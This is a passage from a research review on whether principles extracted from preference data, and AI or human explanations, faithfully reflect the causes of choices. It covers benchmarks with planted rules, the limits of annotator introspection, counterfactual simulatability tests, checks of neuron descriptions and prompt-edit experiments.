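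$$\text{discovery rate}=\frac{|\hat Z\cap Z|}{|Z|}\times\text{RC}$$

A method that finds three of four true features and receives an average mark of 0.6 for them has a discovery rate of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. GPT-4o does the marking. On 100 examples that two people also marked, GPT-4o agreed with them on 89% of feature matches, and 78% of its relationship marks were within one point of theirs on a five-point scale.

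The measure does not penalise false hypotheses, so a method could add ten wrong ones to a complete list of right ones and still score 100%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the measure together with predictive accuracy.

In the easiest setting, one feature determines the label and there are no irrelevant features or random errors. HypoGeniC, which writes new hypotheses when its old ones fail, recovered 93.8% of the true hypotheses there with a DeepSeek model and 75.0% with GPT-4o-mini. The DeepSeek model's rate fell to 40.0% when the researchers flipped some labels at random and to 38.3% when they added irrelevant features. Models did well on decision trees with two levels, but the best model recovered only 38.8% of the true hypotheses with deeper trees.

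Methods usually found the right features but described their effects incorrectly. Across all settings, GPT-4o-mini with HypoGeniC named 95% of the true features but scored only 0.48 for describing how those features relate to the outcome. OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model that received all the training data at once, named 99% and scored 0.52. Current models would probably do better. Naming features is easy when a method may submit 20 hypotheses, and GPT-4o-mini named 71% of the true features without seeing any data.

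The next table compares prediction with recovery, averaged over the synthetic datasets. A language model made the predictions using each method's hypotheses. Some tasks have three or six possible answers, so random guessing would average below 50%.

| Source of hypotheses | GPT-4o-mini: accuracy | GPT-4o-mini: discovery rate | Llama 3.1 70B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 70B: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
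| No hypotheses | 36.2% | – | 36.4% | – |
| Written without data | 37.4% | 21% | 37.7% | 18% |
| Written from examples in one step | 42.7% | 30% | 44.1% | 30% |
| Revised after wrong predictions | 41.5% | 18% | 45.6% | 21% |
| HypoGeniC | 50.0% | 46% | 47.3% | 44% |

Prediction and recovery are related, since HypoGeniC came first on both measures with all four models that Liu and colleagues tested, but they can differ considerably. With Llama, HypoGeniC predicted labels only 1.7 points better than the revised hypotheses did, but it recovered more than twice as much of the truth. With GPT-4o-mini, the revised hypotheses predicted labels about four points better than those written without data but recovered slightly less of the truth. As with refined constitutions, revision may have added exceptions to false hypotheses instead of replacing them.

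On one dataset about the sea, prediction error and discovery rate ranked the methods in opposite ways. The planted rule was that a location's daily sunlight increases with water clarity, particularly when there are fewer clouds. HypoGeniC and the revision method had the smallest prediction errors, but their discovery rate was 0.5, compared with 0.625 for hypotheses written without data. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model and one dataset. Liu and colleagues also found the relationships in this task hard to score, and they trust the prediction errors more.

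A model can do this well without any data by guessing the rule, if it already expects clear water to go with sunlight. In the college admissions task, hypotheses written without data also had discovery rates above 50% in the easiest setting. In the voting task, where the weights were random, their discovery rates stayed below 20%.

Liu and colleagues then reversed the admission rules, so that an F in mathematics might get a student in. Every model except GPT-4o-mini still found the rules in the simpler versions, but the average discovery rate fell below 15% in the more complex ones. The same concern applies to constitutions, because a language model asked to explain why people chose an answer could suggest clarity and accuracy before reading any labels. Finding these principles in a constitution is therefore weak evidence of what the annotators valued.

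### Causes planted in structural models

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a benchmark that uses tables instead of texts and tests each proposed explanation by intervention. Each of its 15 tasks takes column names and typical values from a public dataset, for example on loans or health, but replaces the real relationships with invented ones. A structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes and some random variation, generates between one and ten million rows.

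The benchmark contains 351 planted mechanisms of seven kinds, including effects that begin only above a threshold, apply to a single group, change direction between groups or work through an intermediate variable. In 47 cases, a variable's overall association with the outcome is opposite in direction to its association within groups (Simpson's paradox).

A discovery method sees the table and knows which column is the outcome. It has to propose complete hypotheses, such as that customers who last bought something more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave. To test a proposal, the evaluator sets the named variable $T$ to one value and then to another, recalculates everything that depends on it, and compares the outcome $Y$ within the group $c$ that the hypothesis concerns:

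$$\tau=\mathbb E[Y\mid do(T=t_1),c]-\mathbb E[Y\mid do(T=t_0),c]$$

The notation $do(T=t_1)$ means that the evaluator sets $T$ to $t_1$ instead of selecting rows that already have that value. A proposal passes if it gets the form, direction and conditions right and its claimed effect is within 10% of the measured one. Precision is the share of proposals that pass, and recall is the share of planted mechanisms that a method recovers. A true proposal counts towards precision even if nobody planted the mechanism it describes.

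The researchers also built HypAgent, a method that searches in rounds. A language model proposes six directions, and a program selects the one most strongly associated with the variation in the outcome that earlier hypotheses leave unexplained. The model then analyses the data in more detail and writes a specific hypothesis. If the hypothesis passes several checks, HypAgent subtracts the variation that the hypothesis explains and starts another round. All the language-model methods in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

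| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Claude Code, free to analyse the whole table | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| AutoDiscovery, which looks for surprising results | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Language model guided by a predictive model (XGBoost) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Language model with a sample of rows and no code | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and code | 0.09 | 0.16 |
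| Search for unusual subgroups | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Strongest correlations | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| PC, a standard causal discovery algorithm | 0.00 | 0.00 |

*Searching for What Matters* reports no scores for predicting outcomes on new rows, so it does not directly measure the gap between prediction and recovery. The closest comparison is the method guided by XGBoost, which trains a predictive model, gives a language model the variables most useful for prediction and a sample of the data, and asks it for hypotheses. Only 20% of the hypotheses survived intervention. The near-zero results for correlations and PC are less informative because these methods don't produce the conditions and effect sizes the evaluator requires.

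OpenHypBench also includes planted proxy features, which the researchers call decoys. Each decoy correlates with a real cause because the two share a cause, but it has no effect on the outcome. The researchers do not report how many of the failed proposals named decoys.

HypAgent tries to rule out such explanations by adjusting for confounders. It fits a linear regression on the named variable and the 12 variables most strongly correlated with it, and rejects the hypothesis if the remaining effect is two percentage points or less. This check can also reject true hypotheses. One of the 12 may be a variable through which the effect works, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect. A U-shaped effect may have no overall slope for a linear regression to find, which may be why the XGBoost method did better than HypAgent on U-shaped effects. HypAgent also does not adjust the effect size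 it reports, which is a simple difference between rows, so a confounder can distort that figure even when the hypothesis passes.

HypAgent missed 172 of the 351 planted mechanisms. In 53 cases (31%) it missed a relevant variable. In 87 (51%) it found the variable but described the wrong form of effect, for instance a steady increase where the effect depended on a threshold or a group. In the other 32 (19%) it got the size of the effect wrong. HypAgent had therefore found a relevant variable in about 70% of the misses, which resembles the pattern in HypoBench. The explanation "Choose the more concise response" may fail in the same way if the annotators wanted concise answers only to factual questions.

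### From planted rules to people

Explaining the labels in these experiments is easier than explaining human choices. The labels follow a few fixed rules, and any errors in HypoBench's labels are random, whereas people disagree systematically, change their minds and weigh several things at once. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), which introduces another benchmark of planted mechanisms, observes that earlier tests on empirical data generally lack a fully specified mechanism, so researchers have had to choose between realistic data and a known answer.

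Planted rules are also easy to put into words, because people or language models wrote them as sentences or formulas. In OpenHypBench, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the mechanisms, a related model searched for them, and Opus 4.8 judged whether the answers matched. Models of one family may favour the same kinds of explanation, while an annotator may respond to a tone or rhythm that no model would mention.

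Features in planted datasets are also often more independent than in real data. HypoBench's voting data contain every combination of phrases, so one type of phrase cannot serve as a proxy for another. OpenHypBench has correlated variables, but its tables record the confounders exactly, whereas preference datasets do not.

Success on a planted rule is therefore only weak evidence that a method will find the reasons behind human choices. Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot recover a simple, consistent rule will probably struggle with a complicated one. But this depends on the rule. Liu and colleagues' reversed admission rules were hard to recover partly because they were absurd, whereas most human preferences are not absurd.

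Even complete recovery would establish only feature-level faithfulness, because a formula's outputs have no underlying reasoning to discover beyond the features it uses.

### A test with planted proxies

A fairer test would plant both a true rule and a proxy feature in ordinary preference pairs. Suppose each prompt asks five questions, and a response's thoroughness is the number it answers. The experimenters control length by adding or removing filler. They write 1,000 pairs in which one response is more thorough, and in 800 of them that response is also longer.

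A program labels all the pairs by thoroughness, then makes a second copy of the dataset labelled by length. The two copies contain the same texts and differ in only 200 labels. A method that can identify the true rule should return thoroughness for the first copy and length for the second. If a method returns "choose the longer response" for both, that principle will still score 80% on the first copy.

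Repeating the test with different amounts of overlap would show how much overlap makes the score misleading. For each version, the researchers should report reconstruction accuracy on held-out pairs, accuracy on the pairs where the features conflict, and whether the constitution names the true rule, the proxy or both. They could then add random errors or mix labels from several rules to make the data more like human judgements.

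No one appears to have planted a proxy feature in preference pairs and checked whether the extracted constitution names it instead of the true rule. Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between two qualities in preference data labelled by a known formula, and Hwang and colleagues made a cube's colour a proxy for its size. Both studies trained reward models and did not extract written principles. OpenHypBench requires written hypotheses and includes decoys, but its data are tables of numbers, not preference pairs.

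## Comparing principles with the reasons people give

Human choices have no planted rule to check an explanation against, but researchers can ask annotators why they chose as they did, and some datasets already include the answers. If an annotator wrote that a response was considerate, and a method that never read this comment also identified considerateness, that is some evidence of reason-level faithfulness. Its strength depends on how likely the two were to agree by chance and how well people know their own reasons.

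### Matching written explanations to features

Movva and colleagues ran this check on Community Alignment, where annotators picked the best of four responses and some explained their choice in writing. Their method describes how the responses in a pair differ without using the explanations. For each of 5,000 random pairs, they gave GPT-5 the annotator's explanation and the pair's four active features, the differences that stood out most. GPT-5 then listed any features that the explanation mentioned. It found at least one in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random features that were inactive for the pair.

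An annotator liked a bike tour itinerary because its list format made the route easier to read, which matched the feature "presents information as an itemized list". In a case that failed to match, an annotator praised a restaurant recommendation for mentioning local and sustainable ingredients, but the feature concerned culturally specific or international framing.

The matches show that people often mention the differences the method finds, but not that the method is right about which of them people like. An active feature is a difference between two responses, whether or not it predicts anyone's choice. GPT-5 was also instructed to ignore direction, so a comment from an annotator who enjoyed a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI".

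The rate for inactive features is high partly because every explanation has four chances to match. If features matched independently, a 10% chance for each would produce a rate of about a third, and a 21% chance would produce about 60%. Some features, such as "directly answers with concrete, practical suggestions", are also broad enough to fit much ordinary praise. And because the method keeps only the largest differences in a pair, an inactive feature may describe a smaller difference that the annotator noticed.

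By this rough calculation, an active feature is about twice as likely as an inactive one to appear in the explanation. This is a meaningful difference, but about 40% of the explanations mentioned none of the four features. A stricter test would count only features that predict choices and check that the annotator liked or disliked them as predicted.

### What people value and what they reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared people's general priorities with their ratings of chatbot answers, using data from PRISM. Before talking to any chatbot, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important various attributes of an AI's responses were to them. The analysis uses seven: factuality, helpfulness, safety, creativity, fluency, diversity of viewpoints and fit with the participant's values. Each participant then had about six conversations. In each, up to four models answered the same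 opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

To find out what the ratings rewarded, the researchers measured 12 features of each response's text. Seven were stand-ins for the attributes in the survey. The other five, including length and formatting, had no counterpart there. They then fitted this equation to 29,347 ratings:

$$\text{rating}_j=A_c+\sum_k w_k f_{jk}+M_j+P_j+e_j$$

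Here $\text{rating}_j$ is the participant's rating of response $j$, and $f_{jk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in that response. The term $A_c$ accounts for everything the responses in conversation $c$ share, such as the prompt. The terms $M_j$ and $P_j$ account for the model that wrote the response and its position on the screen, and $e_j$ is the remaining variation. The weight $w_k$ is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in feature $k$.

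| Feature of the text | Survey attribute it stands for | Weight in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | none | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | none | +1.93 |
| Coherence | fluency | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | safety | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, although the survey didn't include it. To test whether people who care more about an attribute also reward it more, the researchers replaced $w_k$ with $w_k+\gamma_k S_{ik}$. Here $S_{ik}$ is the importance that participant $i$ gave attribute $k$ relative to the other six, so a positive $\gamma_k$ means that stated priorities and ratings agree. Across the seven attributes, $\gamma_k$ averaged 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08, so by this measure people's stated priorities barely predicted their ratings.

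The measure may be at fault. The proxy for factuality was a count of numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relation to how factual participants found a response, although they did find longer responses more factual. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore tried another measure, based on how factual, helpful or creative other participants had found the model that wrote the response. With this measure, the average $\gamma_k$ rose to 0.93. It was −0.06 when they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

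People who say they value factuality tend to favour models that others consider factual. This measure is limited because it describes whole models, and models that seemed good in one respect usually seemed good in the others. After the researchers removed this shared quality, the average fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero.

In open comments, 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones, according to a program that missed most of the indirect requests. Participants who asked more often for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations. This held even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict the weight they gave to length, so a survey about abstract qualities can miss a preference that people are able to state.

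After each conversation, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their favourite response. These ratings were much more strongly associated with how well they thought the response had done on that attribute (a standardised association of 0.55) than with the matching text feature (0.03) or length (0.05). The lens model, which distinguishes cues from perceived qualities, would predict this. But participants gave both ratings together, after choosing and in similar words, which could also explain much of the agreement.

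The weights are associations too. The equation has no measure of accuracy or thoroughness, so some of length's 5.56 points may come from the extra content in longer answers. When participants later compared two responses from the same model, length's weight was only 1.84. Weights for individuals were also very noisy. When the researchers estimated them separately from two halves of a participant's conversations, the two sets of weights correlated at about 0.02 on average, while the participant's reported reasons correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 across the halves. A mismatch between someone's stated priorities and fitted weights therefore doesn't prove that the person lacks self-knowledge.

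### Building principles from written reasons

If annotators have explained their choices, a method can start from those explanations instead of inferring the reasons. In Grounded Constitutional AI, Bell and colleagues use a language model to rewrite each written justification in HelpSteer2 as one or more general principles. For example, one annotator preferred a response because it set out a structured plan for explaining a topic, and the model derived the principle that a response should provide a clear and detailed plan or outline. The method then groups similar principles and summarises the five most central ones in each group.

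The last step returns to prediction. A judge applies each summarised principle to the preference pairs, and the principle receives the score

$$\frac{\text{number of correct choices}}{\text{number of pairs to which it applies}+9}$$

The added 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on nine of ten pairs scores 0.47, while one that is right on 140 of 200 scores 0.67. The method keeps the five highest-scoring principles. Every candidate starts from something an annotator wrote, but a reason that the judge has trouble recognising can still score lower than a proxy that it recognises easily. If some annotators praised thoroughness and others praised length, the length principle could score higher for the same reason as in the example of the 100 pairs.

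Starting from reasons seems to change the result. When Bell and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on the same HelpSteer2 data, four of its ten principles called for detail or elaboration. This is also the wrong guess that someone might make from the flurk pair. Only one of the ten principles in Bell and colleagues' own constitution mentions detail.

However, only five of that constitution's ten principles come from reasons people gave for their choices. The other five come from PRISM participants' general statements about how an AI should behave. When 51 people compared the two constitutions, 41 preferred the grounded one for their own use and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. All 70 of the written answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured it. The general statements may account for much of its appeal, since words related to fairness appear in 11.5%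 of them but in only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 justifications. The 51 evaluators also judged only which rules they would like an AI to follow, so their preferences don't show whether the HelpSteer2 annotators had followed those rules.

Bell and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may still explain the data equally well. They consider this an inherent limitation of inferring principles from annotations, but believe justifications bring the inferred principles closer to the ones the annotators used.

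In an earlier method, people state directly which features mattered. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people compared mushrooms that differed in colour, shape, weight and three other features. If someone preferred one mushroom and mentioned only colour and shape, the method treated weight as irrelevant. It then created a new pair by swapping the mushrooms' weights and kept the same label. This produced more accurate reward functions from real participants' answers than using comparisons alone, especially when few features mattered.

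However, Peng and colleagues had given the 36 participants written formulas for how tasty each mushroom was, so the participants were not expressing their own tastes. The study shows that people can report a rule they have just learned, which is easier than working out what influenced their own preferences. With chatbot answers, the method would assume that an annotator who didn't mention length would make the same choice if the two answers' lengths were swapped. That would be wrong for anyone influenced by length without noticing it.

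### How well people know their reasons

The best-known evidence for unnoticed influences comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, disguised as a consumer survey in a shop, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

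Nisbett and Wilson argue that such answers come from general beliefs about causes. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose version lacked the description predicted that it would have had almost the same effect, so the readers' reports were no more accurate than guesses.

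On this account, people report their reasons accurately when the real influence is noticeable and seems a plausible cause. An annotator who rejects an answer because it is in the wrong language will probably say so. Length is easy to notice, but few people would consider it a good reason to prefer an answer, so an annotator influenced by it may say they chose the answer for its accuracy.

The same psychologists found that overall impressions can also change how people perceive particular qualities. In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Similarly, an annotator who already likes a response for some other reason may perceive it as more factual and sincerely give factuality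 as the reason for liking it.

Recent work on chatbot answers shows that people can easily justify choices they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each compared 20 pairs of responses and justified some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 cases. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the rejected response, which wrongly states that Lucifer is a planet.

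The page did not show the two responses together, so participants may have forgotten which one they chose and described the text in front of them. Some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it, since 40% showed some awareness of it at some point in the study. Some justifications also fitted the original choice better than the displayed response. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent, specific justification is not in itself evidence of what caused a choice. It also shows a weakness in the matching test on Community Alignment. An annotator who defended the wrong response would still mention differences between the two, and a test that ignores direction would count many of these as matches.

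### Replies and later evidence

Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also found inappropriate statistical tests in several related experiments, and their reanalysis of one showed that participants knew a good deal about what had influenced them. The critics recommended asking under what conditions people have such knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments cannot show how often people are wrong in general.

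*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that those who use the stocking experiment to show that introspection is untrustworthy have misidentified what introspection is about. This could matter because a shopper who said that the chosen pair felt smoother may have been right about how it felt, even if its position produced the feeling. The report would then correctly state the consideration the shopper used, but not its cause. Similarly, a principle could be faithful to the reasons for a choice without naming the feature that caused it.

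Later experiments found that people know a considerable amount about how they choose between options with several attributes. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compares the weights participants said they gave each attribute with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of the participants also correctly identified the whole method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Decision scientists had predicted much lower accuracy. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, an article on how parents choose schools, puts the typical correlation in earlier research somewhat lower, at 0.40 to 0.70.

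These results come from controlled settings. Judging chatbot answers is harder because annotators aren't given a list of attributes, and qualities such as tone and accuracy are matters of impression. Even a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in the weights unexplained. Self-reports are still useful evidence about annotators' reasons, especially when the questions concern concrete features that people can easily notice.

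A person's explanations can be consistent without being accurate, since someone could give the same mistaken reason every time. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. A classifier could identify the annotator from a single label and explanation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Using the average of 50 such pairs, it succeeded 96.4% of the time. A single explanation mostly reflects the item being judged, so researchers who want to know an annotator's general principles should collect many.

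### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

If a constitution includes "choose the more accurate response" and most annotators also write that accuracy decided their choices, this supports the principle's reason-level faithfulness. But the principle and the annotators' reasons may not be independent. Annotators may name accuracy because people generally believe it ought to matter, and a language model trained on human writing will have learned the same belief. Similarly, the students who had not read about the crib agreed with those who had, although both groups were wrong.

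Researchers could check for this by asking people, or a language model, to guess the annotators' reasons from the responses alone. If the guesses match the principle as often as the annotators' own explanations do, the explanations add little support for the principle. Agreement is more convincing when an outsider would not have expected the reason, as with the annotator who found the first flurk response snarky. It is also more convincing if a principle extracted from one person's choices fits that person's explanations better than those of others who judged the same pairs.

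Even well-supported agreement does not establish feature-level faithfulness. Annotators may have sincerely chosen the response that seemed more accurate, but judged accuracy by how confident the response sounded. Making the rejected response more accurate would then change few of their choices, while making it sound more confident would change many.

Disagreement between the principles and the annotators' reasons has several possible causes. Suppose the constitution favours longer responses but the annotators say they chose for accuracy. Length may correlate with their choices without having affected them. It may have affected their choices without their noticing, as position affected the shoppers. Or longer answers may have seemed more accurate, in which case the principle describes the cue and the annotators describe the quality they perceived. The annotators would write the same explanation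 in all three cases, so their explanations cannot show which is true. The disagreement is evidence against the view that they had "choose the longer response" in mind. To tell whether length changed their choices, we would need to know what they would have chosen if the lengths had been different.

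## Predicting a model's behaviour on changed inputs

A counterfactual prediction test measures how often a reader who has seen an explanation correctly predicts choices on altered inputs. Nearly all such tests are run on AI models, because annotators are much harder to question again.

The flurk pair shows why such a test is stricter than reproducing existing labels. The annotator chose the second response, which was more detailed and more courteous than the first. Suppose one reader receives the principle "choose the more detailed response" and another "choose the more courteous response".

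| Version of the pair | Prediction from "more detailed" | Prediction from "more courteous" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Second response | Second response |
| First response expanded until it is the more detailed one, tone unchanged | First response | Second response |
| First response made equally courteous, detail unchanged | Second response | None |

Both principles reproduce the original label, so they have the same reconstruction accuracy on this pair. They predict different choices on the second version, so the annotator's new choice would count against one of them. The courtesy principle makes no prediction on the third version. If annotators still consistently prefer the second response there, courtesy is at best part of the explanation.

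The result depends on which changes the researchers make. If they changed only the topic, and again paired a long, polite answer with a short, curt one, both readers would probably succeed.

### Precision, generality and plausibility

Earlier researchers usually tested explanations on the input that the model had just explained. Chen and colleagues were the first to test whether free-form written explanations help a reader predict the model's answers on other inputs, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, with the explanation that people in a Muslim-majority country do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

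For each explanation, a language model writes several follow-up questions. A reader infers the explained model's answer to each, or marks the question as one the explanation does not settle. Let $C^*$ be the set of follow-ups that the explanation does settle, $h(x')$ the reader's prediction for follow-up $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbb 1[h(x')=o(x')]$$

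Generality measures how varied those follow-ups are. It is one minus their average similarity $\alpha$, taken over all pairs of different follow-ups:

$$\text{generality}=1-\operatorname{average}\,\alpha(x',x'')$$

The rule about the word "plagiarism" from Inverse Constitutional AI would have low generality, because it applies to only a narrow set of pairs. "Choose the more concise response" would have high generality, whether or not its predictions were right. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between an explanation's generality and how often its predictions were right.

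On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the researchers made models defend answers they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect explanations that are badly wrong.

Precision was higher on preference pairs, at 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% to 93% for GPT-4. But the follow-up pairs may have been too easy. In one example, a model picks baking advice over a comment that contains none, and its explanation is that the advice gives more specific instructions. The follow-up pair contrasts detailed instructions for printing a T-shirt with a suggestion to look on YouTube. The detailed answer is also longer, so a model that always picked the longer response would confirm the prediction. Chen and colleagues used this example to show a language model how to write follow-ups,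 so many of the others probably have the same weakness.

These explanations also concern the models' choices rather than people's. Readers of the explanations predicted the models' choices with 89% precision on average, but the models agreed with the human preferences in the dataset only 67% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. Among explanations of the same input, plausibility and precision correlated at only 0.01. Different raters' scores correlated at 0.39, so noise in the ratings cannot explain the lack of correlation between plausibility and precision. The result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people's opinion of an explanation is not evidence of its faithfulness.

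### Prediction without the explanation

On the preference pairs, GPT-4 predicted choices that included some of its own, and it might have guessed many of these without any explanation. Later studies therefore also have the reader predict without the explanation, as Hase and colleagues did. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes this procedure, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it with both people and language models as readers.

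Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

One study tested 18 language models on tasks such as deciding from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. Each changed input was another record from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. When other models were given a model's explanations, their accuracy in predicting its answers to the changed inputs rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. This is a normalised gain of 11% to 37%, meaning the share of the possible improvement that was achieved. For example, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a normalised gain of one third.

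Most of this gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. This is encouraging for constitutions, because outside models write those too. But it also means that an explanation can improve predictions even if its author had no access to the process behind the choice.

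Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five models that made predictions. GPT-5.2, for example, considered a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle is consistent with the first choice, so only the altered case shows that it did not determine the model's decision.

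### Descriptions of neurons

The closest precedent for an explanation that reproduces data well but has weak causal support comes from research on neurons, the small units inside a neural network. A neuron produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text the model processes. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 passages with a neuron's activations and had it describe what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the activations from the description and the text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, a counterpart of reconstruction accuracy.

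The researchers described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Most descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI warned that even these might fail on other kinds of text because "they are simply describing a correlation". According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the researchers also had a stricter score, which replaces a neuron's activations with the guesses and measures the effect on the model's output. It needed a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation score.

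In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) retested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They collected new sentences containing words that fit each description, along with text that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the words that fit its description, and only 50% of the text it responded to fit the description. One neuron was described as responding to days of the week, but it activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence and not on "Thursday" in another.

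The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If 1% of passages mention 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

$$1-0.99^5\approx 4.9\%$$

The wrong description would therefore usually go undetected. In Huang and colleagues' test, half of the examples that fit the description would contain "2001". The same problem occurs in preference data when pairs that separate two features are rare.

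The researchers also tested whether the model uses these neurons in the way the descriptions suggest. For example, GPT-2 correctly completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If certain neurons carry the location, giving them the activations they have for another country should make the model name that country's capital. Neurons selected by their descriptions usually changed the output no more reliably than randomly selected ones. Only those described as responding to numbers did better. Neurons selected because their activations correlated with the relevant words had much stronger effects, so the weak results were partly due to the descriptions.

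The comparison with constitutions is inexact because replacing activations tests how a neuron affects the model's output, whereas a principle is meant to identify what caused a choice. The retest on new sentences is a closer match, since it measures the response to changed inputs. It also shows that a description can score high on one sample of text and still make large errors on inputs chosen to test it.

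### Experiments on real prompts

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such inputs. Its system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model and edits the prompt to find the cause.

To build the test data, the researchers sampled 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and picked out unexpected behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour, it ran 5 to 15 experiments, each time changing the prompt, collecting 30 new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. A judge then scored how well the experiments supported the proposed explanation.

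In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, had to explain code with a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30. When the investigator kept the original names but removed the surrounding code, the error remained in about 93% of responses. The names, rather than the surrounding code, therefore caused most of the errors.

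Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because each concerns an edit that the investigator had thought worth trying.

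They then tested whether three tools for interpreting a model's activations help a second model judge these claims. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. The table gives AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Model judging the claims | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
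|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools also did not help on a second model, Qwen3-8B.

To find out why, the researchers examined the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's output stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only three claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of causation were common but added almost nothing to what the conversation already showed. A constitution has the opposite problem, because a principle such as "Choose the longer response" presents length as the reason for the choice, although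 the method that produced it found only an association.

Training models to explain themselves did not solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to write explanations like those from the investigations. These explanations were confident and specific, but often wrong. They helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but stronger models predicted less accurately with them than with the conversation alone.

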